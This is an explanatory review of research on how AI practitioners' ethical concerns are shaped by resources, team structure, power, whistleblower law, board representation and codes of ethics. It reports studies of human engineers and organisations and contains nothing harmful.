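The programs were small by current standards, and the engineers could see all their training data. Teams that build on another company's pre-trained model often can't inspect its training data, let alone replace it, so many of them may be unable to make the change that worked best in the experiment.

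The review by Deng and colleagues includes only two experiments of this kind, which suggests that they have remained rare. Dell'Acqua, one of the original researchers, returned to the subject in a doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022). Alongside other experiments on how people work with machines, the thesis treats bias in AI as something managers can limit by practical means. This is a natural way to develop the 2019 result, because managers usually have more control over data and incentives than over their employees' characters.

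### Do practitioners value different things?

Even with good data and enough time, practitioners might pursue aims that the public doesn't share. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 AI practitioners, 743 people chosen to match the US population, and 755 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks such as labelling data. After removing inattentive respondents, they analysed answers from 140 practitioners, 516 members of the public and 607 crowdworkers.

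Respondents first picked the five most important of 12 values. Among the public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

Respondents then rated seven of the values in particular settings, such as a clinic that predicts disease or a streaming company that recommends films. Practitioners generally gave lower ratings than the public. After adjusting for the setting and respondents' backgrounds, Jakesch and colleagues found gaps of 0.10 for accountability, 0.09 for transparency and 0.08 for privacy, against baseline ratings of about 0.8. Practitioners even rated fairness slightly lower, although they were more likely to put it in their top five.

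This is some evidence of weaker inclination, but the gaps are only about a tenth of the baseline, and respondents generally called these values very or extremely important. In the third part of the survey, which is closer to a real decision, respondents chose which of two conflicting values, such as privacy or accuracy, a development team should put first. With the same adjustments, practitioners did not differ significantly from the public on any of the five conflicts. A small difference might not show up in a sample of 140, but nothing here suggests practitioners would make radically different trade-offs.

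Part of the disagreement comes from who works in AI. Women and black respondents gave higher ratings on average, and fewer of them were practitioners, which accounts for about 15% of the gap between the practitioners' ratings and the public's. Politics matters more for fairness. The practitioners were twice as likely as the public to describe themselves as liberal (52% against 26%), which accounts for about 27% of the two groups' disagreement about fairness.

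Seth suspected that a political gulf between designers and drivers caused Uber's demanding incentives. The survey did find a political gap between practitioners and the public, but not in the direction he expected, since practitioners' politics made them more likely to favour fairness. The survey didn't cover pay or unions, so Seth could still be right about Uber.

Familiarity with user research predicted higher ratings for four of the seven values, while familiarity with machine learning did not predict ratings for any of them. This fits Seth's observation that field staff at Gram Vaani felt more responsible for users than the engineers did. It's also possible that people who already care about users choose jobs in which they meet them.

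The practitioners are unlikely to be typical. Of the original 175, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey about AI ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the true gap with the public could be larger.

Later surveys only partly agree on what practitioners value. Deng and colleagues compared four surveys, including this one, and report that privacy ranked first in all of them. Fairness and transparency were among the higher priorities in the two surveys from 2022 and 2023, but ranked below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility in the two from 2024 and 2025. The samples and contexts differed, so practitioners' views may not have changed.

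A ranking also gives little idea of how people reach a decision. Two engineers may both rank safety first, but one may treat it as a limit nobody should cross while the other weighs it against the launch date. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) criticises the 2022 survey for this and follows up with interviews of people working on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

### How shortages wear down motivation

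Even if practitioners mostly care about roughly the right things, their employers may make it hard to keep caring. Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI teams are often severely understaffed. Companies assign engineers to the main product first, which leaves few people to test it. The product team usually sets the timetable too. Practitioners studied by Lancaster et al. (2024) and Smith et al. (2025) said they had time for only superficial bias checks, although they were capable of deeper ones. Managers often resist responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

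Practitioners say they become frustrated as a result. Some say colleagues avoid responsible AI work in favour of projects with better resources. Others carry on, take on tasks well outside their jobs and burn out. Many worry that fairness reviews and documentation are becoming formalities. Employees have little reason to write a good report if they know nobody will act on it.

If the people who care most keep moving to other projects, an outsider could easily get the wrong impression that those who remain never cared much. A manager might conclude that the team needs a lecture on ethics, when people actually left because of the lack of time.

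Interviews alone can't establish that shortages cause the loss of motivation, because unmotivated people may also complain more about resources. In the 2019 experiment, Cowgill and colleagues assigned the better data at random, and the engineers who received it chose to work longer. The task was short and graded, unlike years of work in an understaffed team, but the experiment shows that giving people better resources can increase their effort.

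Pressure from outside the team can also raise the priority of the work, however individual staff feel about it. In two of the reviewed studies, efforts to make AI systems explainable gained support once customers showed that they wanted explainable systems. Regulation can have a similar effect. Practitioners also appeal to reputation and long-term profit, but many fear that these arguments produce only superficial compliance.

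### How much of ability comes from the organisation

Staff get nearly all their time for responsible AI work from their organisation. An employee can stay late, but she can't move the launch date or hire a colleague. Authority also comes mostly from the organisation, through decision rights and reporting lines. Tools depend less on the organisation, since anyone can download a free fairness toolkit. But practitioners usually have to adapt it to their own product, and the data they need to run it belong to their employer or a supplier.

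Knowledge depends least on the employer, since people also learn at university and on their own, but the organisation still chooses whom to hire, who runs testing and whether to train them. Madaio and others found in 2024 that practitioners learned much of their responsible AI work on the job, from mentors and colleagues. When a company gives this work to someone without the expertise, their lack of knowledge is partly the result of a staffing decision.

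Team members therefore get most of their ability to act responsibly through the organisation, although no study gives a percentage. Deng and colleagues similarly argue that responsible practice depends less on any single tool or person than on whether organisations create the conditions to sustain it. Their evidence comes largely from employees, who may be quicker to see their employer's failings than their own.

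This supports Seth's focus on the organisation more than a focus on culture. Staff at some start-ups recognised that they should test for bias but had little capacity to do so while their company was struggling to survive. Changing shared assumptions would not have provided the money for the tests. In a rich company where staff have equally little capacity for testing, culture is a more plausible explanation, because managers could pay for the work and have decided that other things matter more.

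Some differences between people remain even when they receive the same help. Everyone in the guidance group of the 2019 experiment got the same paper and worked on the same task, but only a minority understood the paper and used it to reduce bias.

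## How do team structure and power decide what happens to a concern?

An employee who spots a problem with a product usually can't fix it alone. Her concern has to reach somebody with the authority to change or stop the product, and it may pass through several people on the way.

An engineer interviewed for *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) raised concerns on two projects, with very different results. On the first, he found a fault in a simulation of construction cranes. Several well-known crane accidents had put everyone on edge, so his colleagues investigated and traced the fault to a data entry error. On the other, a client wanted software that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties when deciding whether they qualified for insurance. He realised that this would deny some people flood insurance, and suggested that the software answer "maybe" for houses near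 a boundary so that someone could check them. The client said she didn't care. He got in trouble with his manager for speaking out of turn, and resigned when the manager threatened to fire him.

The engineer was able to find both faults and willing to report them, so his ability and willingness don't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that everyone on the crane project had a reason to want an accurate simulation, while the rounding disadvantaged householders who had no say. The workplace cultures may also have differed. He recalled feeling lonely in one consulting job and, in another, trusting the client enough to raise his concerns.

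### When harm is another team's job

Some concerns are never raised because the person who notices the problem thinks it is someone else's responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI systems could cause harm, but almost always thought someone outside their own team should deal with it.

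Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that programmers can use without understanding how they work. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also encourages developers to see themselves as suppliers who have no further responsibility once they hand over a component.

A surveillance system at a power plant, for example, might begin as academic research, become a free pretrained model, and reach the plant through a contractor who retrains it on site. People who worked near the start of such chains felt they had little control over harm. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. If a customer turned the pipes into gun barrels, he didn't see how he could prevent the harm, because he hadn't made the gun.

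An engineer in the middle of a supply chain, who built machine translation demos, did not think it was his job to address bias in the output. He had taken the components from other people, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias and the client to take final responsibility. Even a technical lead who sold virtual reality software directly to defence companies was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users. He worried more about his supplier, Facebook, which made the headsets.

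These attitudes are understandable, since the translation engineer could not know how every client would use his work. But he was relying on a stranger to check for bias, and that stranger might assume the engineer had already checked.

Knowledge about risks may not travel down the supply chain either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses an AI system may be unaware of its risks: suppliers keep what they know confidential, they don't realise that they have created a risk, or the risk comes from how their components interact. In the last case, an employee at any one supplier could examine her own part carefully and find nothing to report. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack modularity. Developers may therefore be mistakenly dividing up responsibility as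 if each part caused harm independently.

The 27 interviews show how this reasoning works, but not how common it is. All but one of the interviewees were men, and Widder and Nafus found some of them through existing contacts. Later papers repeat the conclusion without adding much independent evidence. *No One to Blame* (2026), which lists nine conditions that make AI unaccountable, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) both cite Widder and Nafus for the idea that dividing up work also dilutes responsibility.

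Modularity is also hard to use as evidence that culture matters more than design, because it involves both. Building from components is a technical design choice, dividing teams to match the components is structure, and believing that harm is another team's concern is culture. Widder and Nafus consider the technical practice and the beliefs inseparable.

Direct contact with the people affected can overcome the belief even when the structure stays the same. One interviewee's team had a potential client who wanted "object tracking" in a garment factory. In the client's videos, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would report workers for taking a break, and her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. Gram Vaani's engineers rarely had this kind of contact with callers.

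Widder and Nafus suggest ways to pass on more knowledge without abandoning modular software. Developers could document what they know about a component's flaws and origins, even if it is incomplete, and customers could require this documentation in their contracts. This would help the translation engineer's client if somebody there reads the document and has the authority to act on it.

### Ownership, metrics and rank

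Even within a single company, someone still has to be responsible for a concern. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who did responsible AI work at 19 organisations, mainly in the United States. Eleven were volunteering time outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on their projects alone. One said that when someone raised a new issue, people tended to ask, "Whose job is this?"

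In several organisations, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch. Some volunteers risked their careers to do this. A company that relies on volunteers depends on luck, because nobody will check the models if the volunteers are busy.

Rakova and colleagues sorted what they heard into common practices, less common "emerging" ones, and those that interviewees wanted:

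| Question | Common | Emerging | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the organisation act? | After bad publicity or legal pressure | Before problems become public, through reviews and staff training | Early enough to anticipate risks, with tools and processes to support staff |
| How does it measure success? | Revenue, clicks and user numbers | Some measures of responsible AI risk | Effects on society count towards product teams' targets |
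| Who is accountable? | Often nobody in particular | Several teams, with review boards and ways to escalate concerns | Every product team, with a required review before new features launch |
| How does it settle conflicts? | Through individuals' values and personal contacts | Through formal incentives, which may be too rigid | Through company-wide priorities that shape individual goals |

The emerging practices are not always an improvement. Some interviewees' companies rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not the problem needed one. An engineer at such a company would gain more from inventing a new bias-correction algorithm than from persuading colleagues to drop an unnecessary feature.

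Metrics can also lead a company to drop a concern, even when someone is responsible for it. Most interviewees struggled to show what their work achieved, because a delayed launch appears in the figures but a prevented harm does not. Some argued in the company's terms that fixing a problem before release costs less than fixing it after a scandal, but that argument works only for harms likely to become scandals.

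Concerns have an advantage when people can quantify them. Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, suggest that organisations prefer to tackle problems with visible results, because managers can then show success and be rewarded for it. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, warns that the prestige of quantified methods can make lived experience seem a less legitimate basis for a complaint. A team may therefore take a chart of error rates more seriously than a colleague's account of being misidentified.

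Rank also affects whether people listen to a concern. Several of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that others listened to them because of their own seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but could not get that team and his or her managers to communicate well, and said, "More senior people are making the decisions". Where there was no formal route for a concern, its progress often depended on whom the employee knew and trusted.

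Viganò and colleagues found a similar pattern in Switzerland in 2024, when they interviewed 11 practitioners and academic advisers and held a workshop with 13 people. Responsibility was usually scattered across legal, IT and digital responsibility teams, and top managers took little part. One interviewee said a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might look for ways around the checks. So even when a company has a form for raising a concern, a person responsible for it and a review board, the concern can still be dropped if the people in charge of the project don't want to hear it.

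Both studies rely on people who do or advise on responsible AI work and have an interest in giving it more authority. Neither compares harm to users between organisations that have the recommended practices and those that don't. The interviews are stronger evidence of where concerns get stuck than of how many harmful products better procedures would prevent.

### What engineers did about their concerns

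Widder and colleagues studied the problem from the perspective of ordinary software engineers. In 2022 they surveyed 115 people, who had been coding for an average of 17 years, and interviewed 21 of them. Most of the interviewees were contractors, worked for companies that sell to other businesses, or wrote software at organisations outside the technology industry, so the study usefully complements the interviews at large AI companies.

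The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Far fewer people mentioned the environment, job losses or inequality. The researchers specifically sought people who had experienced ethical concerns, so these figures don't measure what share of all engineers have such concerns.

What happened to a concern depended more on how much it threatened the business than on its subject. Widder and colleagues distinguish concerns about a bug, an intended feature, a whole product, and the organisation's reason for existing. The crane fault was a bug, and fixing it helped everyone. The rounding of coordinates was a feature the client had requested. Another interviewee worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender and objected to payday lending itself. He saw no point in raising this, because he would have been asking the founders to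 close their company.

Many engineers first proposed a technical fix for their concerns. One worried about an app that tracked employees on their personal phones, and suggested switching tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the change because it was too much work.

Others presented an ethical concern as a business one. A machine learning researcher feared that software for identifying faces would enable surveillance. He told managers that his understaffed team lacked the resources to build the software, and persuaded them to switch to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. This worked because the safer product also needed fewer resources, and the same argument would have counted against him if it had needed more.

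Some engineers refused. A few deliberately did poor work, including one who built a system that was bad at getting past spam filters. Others asked to move to another project, which was easier for senior staff and at companies with many projects. One engineer feared that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He told his manager that he would not do it and to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered the update.

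Resignation had mixed results. One person turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. But after the engineer who had opposed the phone tracking left, he heard that the client had cancelled the project. A resignation seems more likely to stop a project if the engineer is hard to replace, which gives junior staff with common skills the least power.

Money was a major reason for staying silent. People with children, medical conditions or debts had more to lose, while those with savings or parents who could help found it easier to leave. Immigrants whose visas depended on their jobs might have to find another employer quickly or leave the country. Some feared that a former employer would give them a bad reference. One interviewee in the aid sector had a contract that prevented dismissal, but after they raised a concern, the director told them that the sector was small and their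 career in it was nearly over.

Speaking up was also distressing. The engineer who lost the argument about flood insurance became anxious and depressed, and afterwards avoided getting too involved in new jobs so he could leave more easily. Experiences like his may make the most conscientious employees less likely to speak up again.

Engineers found it easier to speak up where they had trust, respect and access to executives, and harder under hostile or authoritarian managers. But some said a friendly boss also made it harder, because they didn't want to spoil the relationship. One found that working remotely helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Measures of how well colleagues get along could therefore miss, or even hide, a reluctance to object.

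Pressure can also come from the top. For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Of these, 81% thought the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced their products' design a fair amount or a great deal. Developers can misjudge what their leaders believe, and the researchers did not check these impressions against decisions the companies had made. But if the developers are right, an employee who questions a product's purpose may have to persuade the person who chose it.

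According to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), 74% of the same developers would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. The figure doesn't separate those who would approve of the feature from those who would build it because they feared for their jobs. Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers had become more afraid of not finding another job. The engineer from the crane project was more confident in 2022, recalling that every developer he knew still had work after the 2008 financial crash. If employees' power to refuse depends on the job market, a weaker market can reduce that power even if their company's culture stays the same.

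### Matching remedies to obstacles

Ruster uses a framework by Nabavi and Browne to sort remedies into four levels. In the flood insurance case, an engineer could intervene at any of them:

- **Parameters:** round the coordinates less coarsely.
- **Processes:** require a test of houses near boundaries before each release.
- **Pathways:** change the rules and incentives, for instance by letting engineers appeal when a client rejects a warning.
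- **Purpose:** ask whether software should be making this decision at all.

Ruster then places four barriers to responsible practice on the same scale: the belief that technology is neutral, modularity, employees' lack of power, and organisational culture. Together, these barriers operate at all four levels, while technical approaches such as fairness toolkits affect only parameters and processes. On this view, buying better testing software does not address an employee's fear of using the results.

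The mapping is useful for checking whether a remedy fits the problem, but it is based on Ruster's reading of earlier studies, including those by Rakova and Widder, and isn't an empirical finding. The mismatch follows partly from the definitions, because Ruster classes audits and impact assessments as technical and then places technical practices at the two lower levels. An audit that can block a release would change who holds power, even if it is classed as technical.

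A simple model shows why improving one step in handling a concern may not be enough. Suppose someone has to notice a problem, speak up, find a person who accepts responsibility, convince that person, and get a decision to act. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the organisation will fix 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its problems. Training that made employees notice every problem would raise this to 41%. A second route for concerns, with the same chance of success at each step after noticing, would raise it to 52%. The real gain from a second route would probably be smaller, since an employee who is too frightened to use one route may be too frightened to use the other.

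### A right to halt a release

Some remedies would reduce the number of people a concern has to pass through before someone can act on it. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to oversight committees and board members, to be able to veto a system. They thought no other consideration should overrule a decision to stop.

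The engineer who refused to work on the hospital update in effect vetoed it, but he had to risk his job to do so. A formal right to veto work would make this less dangerous. It would also have helped with the flood insurance software, where the engineer's warning reached both the client and his manager, but neither wanted to act.

However, an absolute veto also lets someone who is mistaken stop a release. If 20 people each had a veto, and each independently made a wrong objection to 1% of releases, they would block about 18% of releases without good reason. Some of those releases might contain urgent safety fixes. A temporary halt followed by a quick independent review would reduce the harm from mistaken objections, although the reviewers would need protection from the same commercial pressure. The workshop produced the proposal but did not test it, and its participants were already interested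 in responsible AI.

### Protected reporting

Whistleblower laws give employees a way to raise concerns outside the chain of command. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most computationally demanding AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act counts a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

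These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on other laws. Few of the concerns that Widder and colleagues collected would come close to the law's threshold for catastrophe. Older Californian law protects employees who report suspected illegality more generally, but it does little for someone who objects to a lawful product.

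The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and job applicants. Organisations with at least 50 workers must set up internal reporting channels, and an employer who penalises a whistleblower has to prove it had another justification. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act. This could help an engineer whose company skips a legally required risk assessment. It would do less for one who thinks a properly assessed system is unfair, because the directive protects people who report breaches of EU law.

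Legal protection also works better against dismissal than against subtler punishment. The aid worker's contract already ruled out dismissal, but other employers in a small sector could still refuse to hire a known troublemaker.

### Acting together

Employees who act as a group are harder to replace or single out. One of the 21 people Widder and colleagues interviewed thought managers might give way if they expected to lose many staff at once. But only one or two interviewees mentioned unions (the paper gives both figures), and the one who had tried to organise colleagues had been doing it alone.

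Collective action has sometimes changed a company's decision. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But in 2024 the company fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Palantir also continued to supply software to US immigration authorities after losing, by its chief executive's account, some of his favourite employees over the work.

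These cases differ in too many ways to show what made the first protest succeed. They also provide little evidence about harms that employees don't notice or don't mind. Collective action gives more weight to whatever employees want, which may be higher pay or a popular military contract, so it serves users only when enough employees take their side.

### Seats on the board

Seth's proposal to put employees on company boards would give them a permanent voice, so they would not have to protest each time they had a concern. Germany has long required many companies to have employees on their boards, a system called codetermination. A change in the law allowed economists to study its effects.

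German stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees generally had to keep giving workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards if they had registered before August 1994, but not if they registered later. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies registered just before and just after the change, and found that worker directors had no effect on wages or on labour's share of income. If anything, companies with worker directors invested more. This is some evidence against the fear that employees would use their seats to take too much money out of the company.

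In a 2022 review, *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer concluded that codetermination's effects on workers and companies were generally either zero or small and positive. One of their explanations is that codetermination laws give workers little real authority. Shareholders' representatives can outvote worker directors who hold a third of the board seats.

Neither work measured outcomes related to responsible technology, such as harm to users or how companies handled internal warnings. Worker directors could still help with these, since they can ask about risks that managers would prefer not to discuss. But they represent employees, and if employees' salaries depend on a harmful product, worker directors may have as much reason as shareholders to keep selling it.

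## Do stated values change what people do?

An employee with no veto or board seat can still challenge her company by quoting its principles. Most large companies publish a list of values, and professional bodies publish codes of ethics. To find out whether these statements matter, researchers have compared companies' published values with their employees' opinions, given a code of ethics to some people but not others, and reminded bankers of their jobs before giving them a chance to cheat.

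These tests measure different things. A list of values might describe a company inaccurately and still make an employee reconsider a decision. A workplace might also affect people's honesty even if none of them has read the list.

### Published values and the view from inside

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, found that the values a company proclaims appear irrelevant to its performance, but that companies do better when employees see top managers as trustworthy and ethical. In a 2013 working paper of the same title, the three economists reported that 85% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, advertised corporate values on their websites. Innovation was the most popular, at 80%, followed by integrity and respect at 70%. Companies that advertised integrity had more satisfied customers, but the economists found no link with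 profitability or class action lawsuits.

To measure how employees saw their companies, the economists used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. More than 400,000 full-time employees at 679 companies rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words" from 1 to 5. The economists compared these ratings with Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. When perceived integrity was one standard deviation higher, Tobin's q was 0.19 standard deviations higher.

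Happy employees may rate everything generously, including their managers' honesty. The economists tried to remove this effect by controlling for answers to less relevant statements, such as whether the workplace was physically safe, and the link remained. They accept that this doesn't prove integrity causes success. A profitable company may find it easier to keep its promises.

*The Value of Corporate Values*, a preliminary 2011 draft, directly compares the values that 197 companies advertised on their websites with employees' ratings. Employees at companies that advertised integrity did not rate their employer's integrity any higher, and the other advertised values did not correlate with ratings either. Managers' ratings matched the websites no better than other employees' did. With 197 companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so the study could have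 missed a weak link. The companies had also applied for a place on a list of the best employers, so the sample probably excluded many companies whose practice was furthest from their stated values.

Sull and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2020 using reviews that employees post on Glassdoor. In *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, they gave each stated value more weight if the company listed fewer values. Innovation counted for 25% at Charles Schwab, which had four values, and 5% at Quicken Loans, which had 19. They then ranked companies within each industry and compared the rankings with how positively employees wrote about each value.

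The article reports no correlation between official values and employees' views. Four of the nine correlations, including those for collaboration and diversity, were negative. But according to a footnote, the correlations for agility, innovation and respect were positive and statistically significant. Companies that stressed these values therefore lived up to them slightly better. The effect was small. Among 444 companies, a correlation as small as 0.12 is significant at the 1% level, and it would account for only about 1.5% of the variation in employees' views. The correlation for integrity was not significant.

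Both studies measure climate, since they rely on what employees report, and neither measures harm to users. They also compare companies at a single point in time, which can mislead if companies adopt values to repair a bad reputation. Deutsche Bank, for example, says living by its values will help restore the trust it lost in the financial crisis. If the least honest companies are the most likely to advertise integrity, and doing so makes them a little more honest, they might end up looking average, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the values had done nothing. Ratings from before and after a company adopted its values would be better evidence.

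Even so, the studies give outsiders good reason not to infer a company's culture from its website. Volkswagen and Wells Fargo both listed ethics or integrity among their values in the years before their scandals came to light. The same caution applies to companies that leave a value out. Sull and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of internet companies listed integrity, compared with 65% of all companies, but this doesn't show that internet companies are less honest.

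### Decoupling

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice. In *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s*, first published in 1999, Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (2013) show how easily such a gap could arise. In late 1994 they sent questionnaires to the officers responsible for ethics at 990 of the largest American companies, and 254 replied.

Almost all the companies (98%) dealt with ethics in some formal document, and 78% had a separate code. About 90% required employees to confirm at least once that they had received the policy or code. However, many companies did little to put these documents into practice. Just over half (54%) had a single officer in charge of ethics, and only about a quarter of all the companies had one who spent more than a tenth of their time on it. At 62% of companies, the chief executive never gave employees a live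 or recorded message about ethics.

These figures describe formal programmes, and the survey did not assess whether the programmes worked. Weaver and colleagues warn against assuming that a company with a small programme is unethical, because ordinary managers may handle ethics instead. A department head's comments in a performance appraisal can matter as much as an ethics officer's training session. But the respondents were mostly reporting on their own programmes, so they may have exaggerated how much support the programmes received.

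The same researchers tested an explanation for decoupling in *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999). Their results generally supported the theory that outside pressure encourages programmes that are easy to decouple, while commitment from top managers can also produce programmes that are part of everyday work. The effect of outside pressure makes sense, because it is much easier for a regulator or journalist to check whether a company has a code than whether a product team follows it.

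AI companies have had similar problems. In 2024 Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues, respondents broadly agreed that their companies had policies on responsible AI. But organisations struggled to apply the guidelines that large technology companies had published, largely because the guidelines were not matched to particular stages of building a system. Ruster quotes Bughin's conclusion that "extensive operationalization remains rare". This conclusion is more convincing because executives have little reason to understate their companies' efforts.

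Decoupling can occur even when people are sincere about their values. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, a field where people broadly share a commitment to the cause. They found that interviewees often had genuine ethical commitments, but their professions and institutions affected which problems they noticed and acted on.

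An investigator may put detection and evidence first, for example, while someone who supports survivors may put safety first. Both could sign the same statement about protecting victims and still disagree about software that searches escort adverts for signs of trafficking, because those signs also appear in adverts for consensual sex work. Fourteen interviews can't show how often such disagreements explain the gap between stated values and what people do, but where they do, urging staff to take the principle more seriously won't help much.

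### Giving developers a code of ethics

An experiment can isolate the effect of a written statement of values, which surveys of companies can't do because companies choose their own values. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. The 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers who took part imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer.

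The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and received a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, or short descriptions of a dilemma. The researchers based seven on questions programmers posted online and took four from an earlier study. In one, the developer could download data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Participants chose what they would do or said they were unsure.

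The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded the two students who seemed not to have read the code properly.

Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. In the hard drive case, 32 of the 34 students without the code chose to stay late, as did 27 of the 29 with it. The code could have helped more in another vignette, which resembled the Volkswagen scandal, where cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. But the published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) would write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not (38%).

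The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. For the test-evading software, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 13-point reduction to a 24-point increase. The control group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compares a detailed code with a general assurance. It can't show how either compares with saying nothing about ethics.

A vignette experiment can isolate the effect of reading something because participants are randomly assigned what to read, but it measures only what people say they would do. These developers had no deadline and no manager to disappoint, and they had to choose between two actions when in real life they might have found a third. A few minutes of reading also can't reproduce years at a company that trains people in its code and dismisses those who break it. Participants may also have given flattering answers, though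 the number willing to evade a test suggests that many didn't.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies of simulated decisions which found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. In the 2019 experiment on machine learning engineers, which tested real work instead of intentions, a short reminder about bias did little to reduce it.

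Concrete examples may have more influence than principles. After the ACM experiment, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. But the researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway.

### Reminding bankers of their jobs

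A workplace could affect conduct even if its published values don't. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal tested this in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss was worth about $20, and the employees could lie without being caught. Beforehand, some answered questions about their jobs, and the rest about everyday matters such as watching television.

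The bankers who had answered everyday questions reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected by chance. Those who had thought about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. If half their tosses lost, they reported about 16% of the losing tosses as wins (8.2 of every 50). Reminding people in other industries of their jobs had no such effect.

Unlike the ACM experiment, this one measured behaviour with money at stake. Cohn and his colleagues concluded that the prevailing business culture in banking undermines honesty. But thinking about a job at a bank also means thinking about money and bonuses, so part of the effect may come from incentives rather than culture. The difference between the groups was also only about two-thirds of a winning toss per person, so it is important to repeat the experiment with more people.

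Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019). Reminding the bankers of their jobs did not make them significantly more dishonest. The original researchers replied in *Selective participation may undermine replication attempts* (2019) that banks that agree to such a study may be unusually honest, since a bank that fears the result can refuse.

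This is a reasonable objection to treating the later study as a refutation. It doesn't establish the broader claim about banking, however, because the original evidence came from a single bank, which had also agreed to take part. The banks may really have differed, which would fit the idea that organisational culture matters. To confirm that, a study would need to measure each bank's culture separately from its employees' cheating.

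The coin tosses also differ from most decisions in a technology project. The bankers cheated privately for their own gain, whereas an engineer who launches a poorly tested model often does so with her manager's approval and may gain nothing from it. Neither banker experiment tested whether a statement of values could counteract the workplace's influence.

### When stated values seem to bind

A code can be useful without changing anyone's private judgement. An employee who already objects to a task can cite the code as a reason to decline, which may be safer than citing only her own conscience. The consultancy McKinsey has for decades told its staff that they have an "obligation to dissent", which makes objecting part of the job. The ACM experiment could not detect whether a code helps people object, because its participants had nobody to argue with. Seth thinks a clear mandate also helps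 teams settle disagreements about priorities.

But a value helps in an argument only if the other side also has to respect it. The engineer who objected to the flood insurance software would probably have gained little by quoting a commitment to fairness, because neither his client nor his manager was willing to listen.

Employees' beliefs about the purpose of an ethics programme may matter too. *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs*, a survey at a large financial services company, linked seven outcomes to employees' belief that its programme aimed to affirm ethical values. The survey can't show which came first, since employees who already behave well may also think better of the programme.

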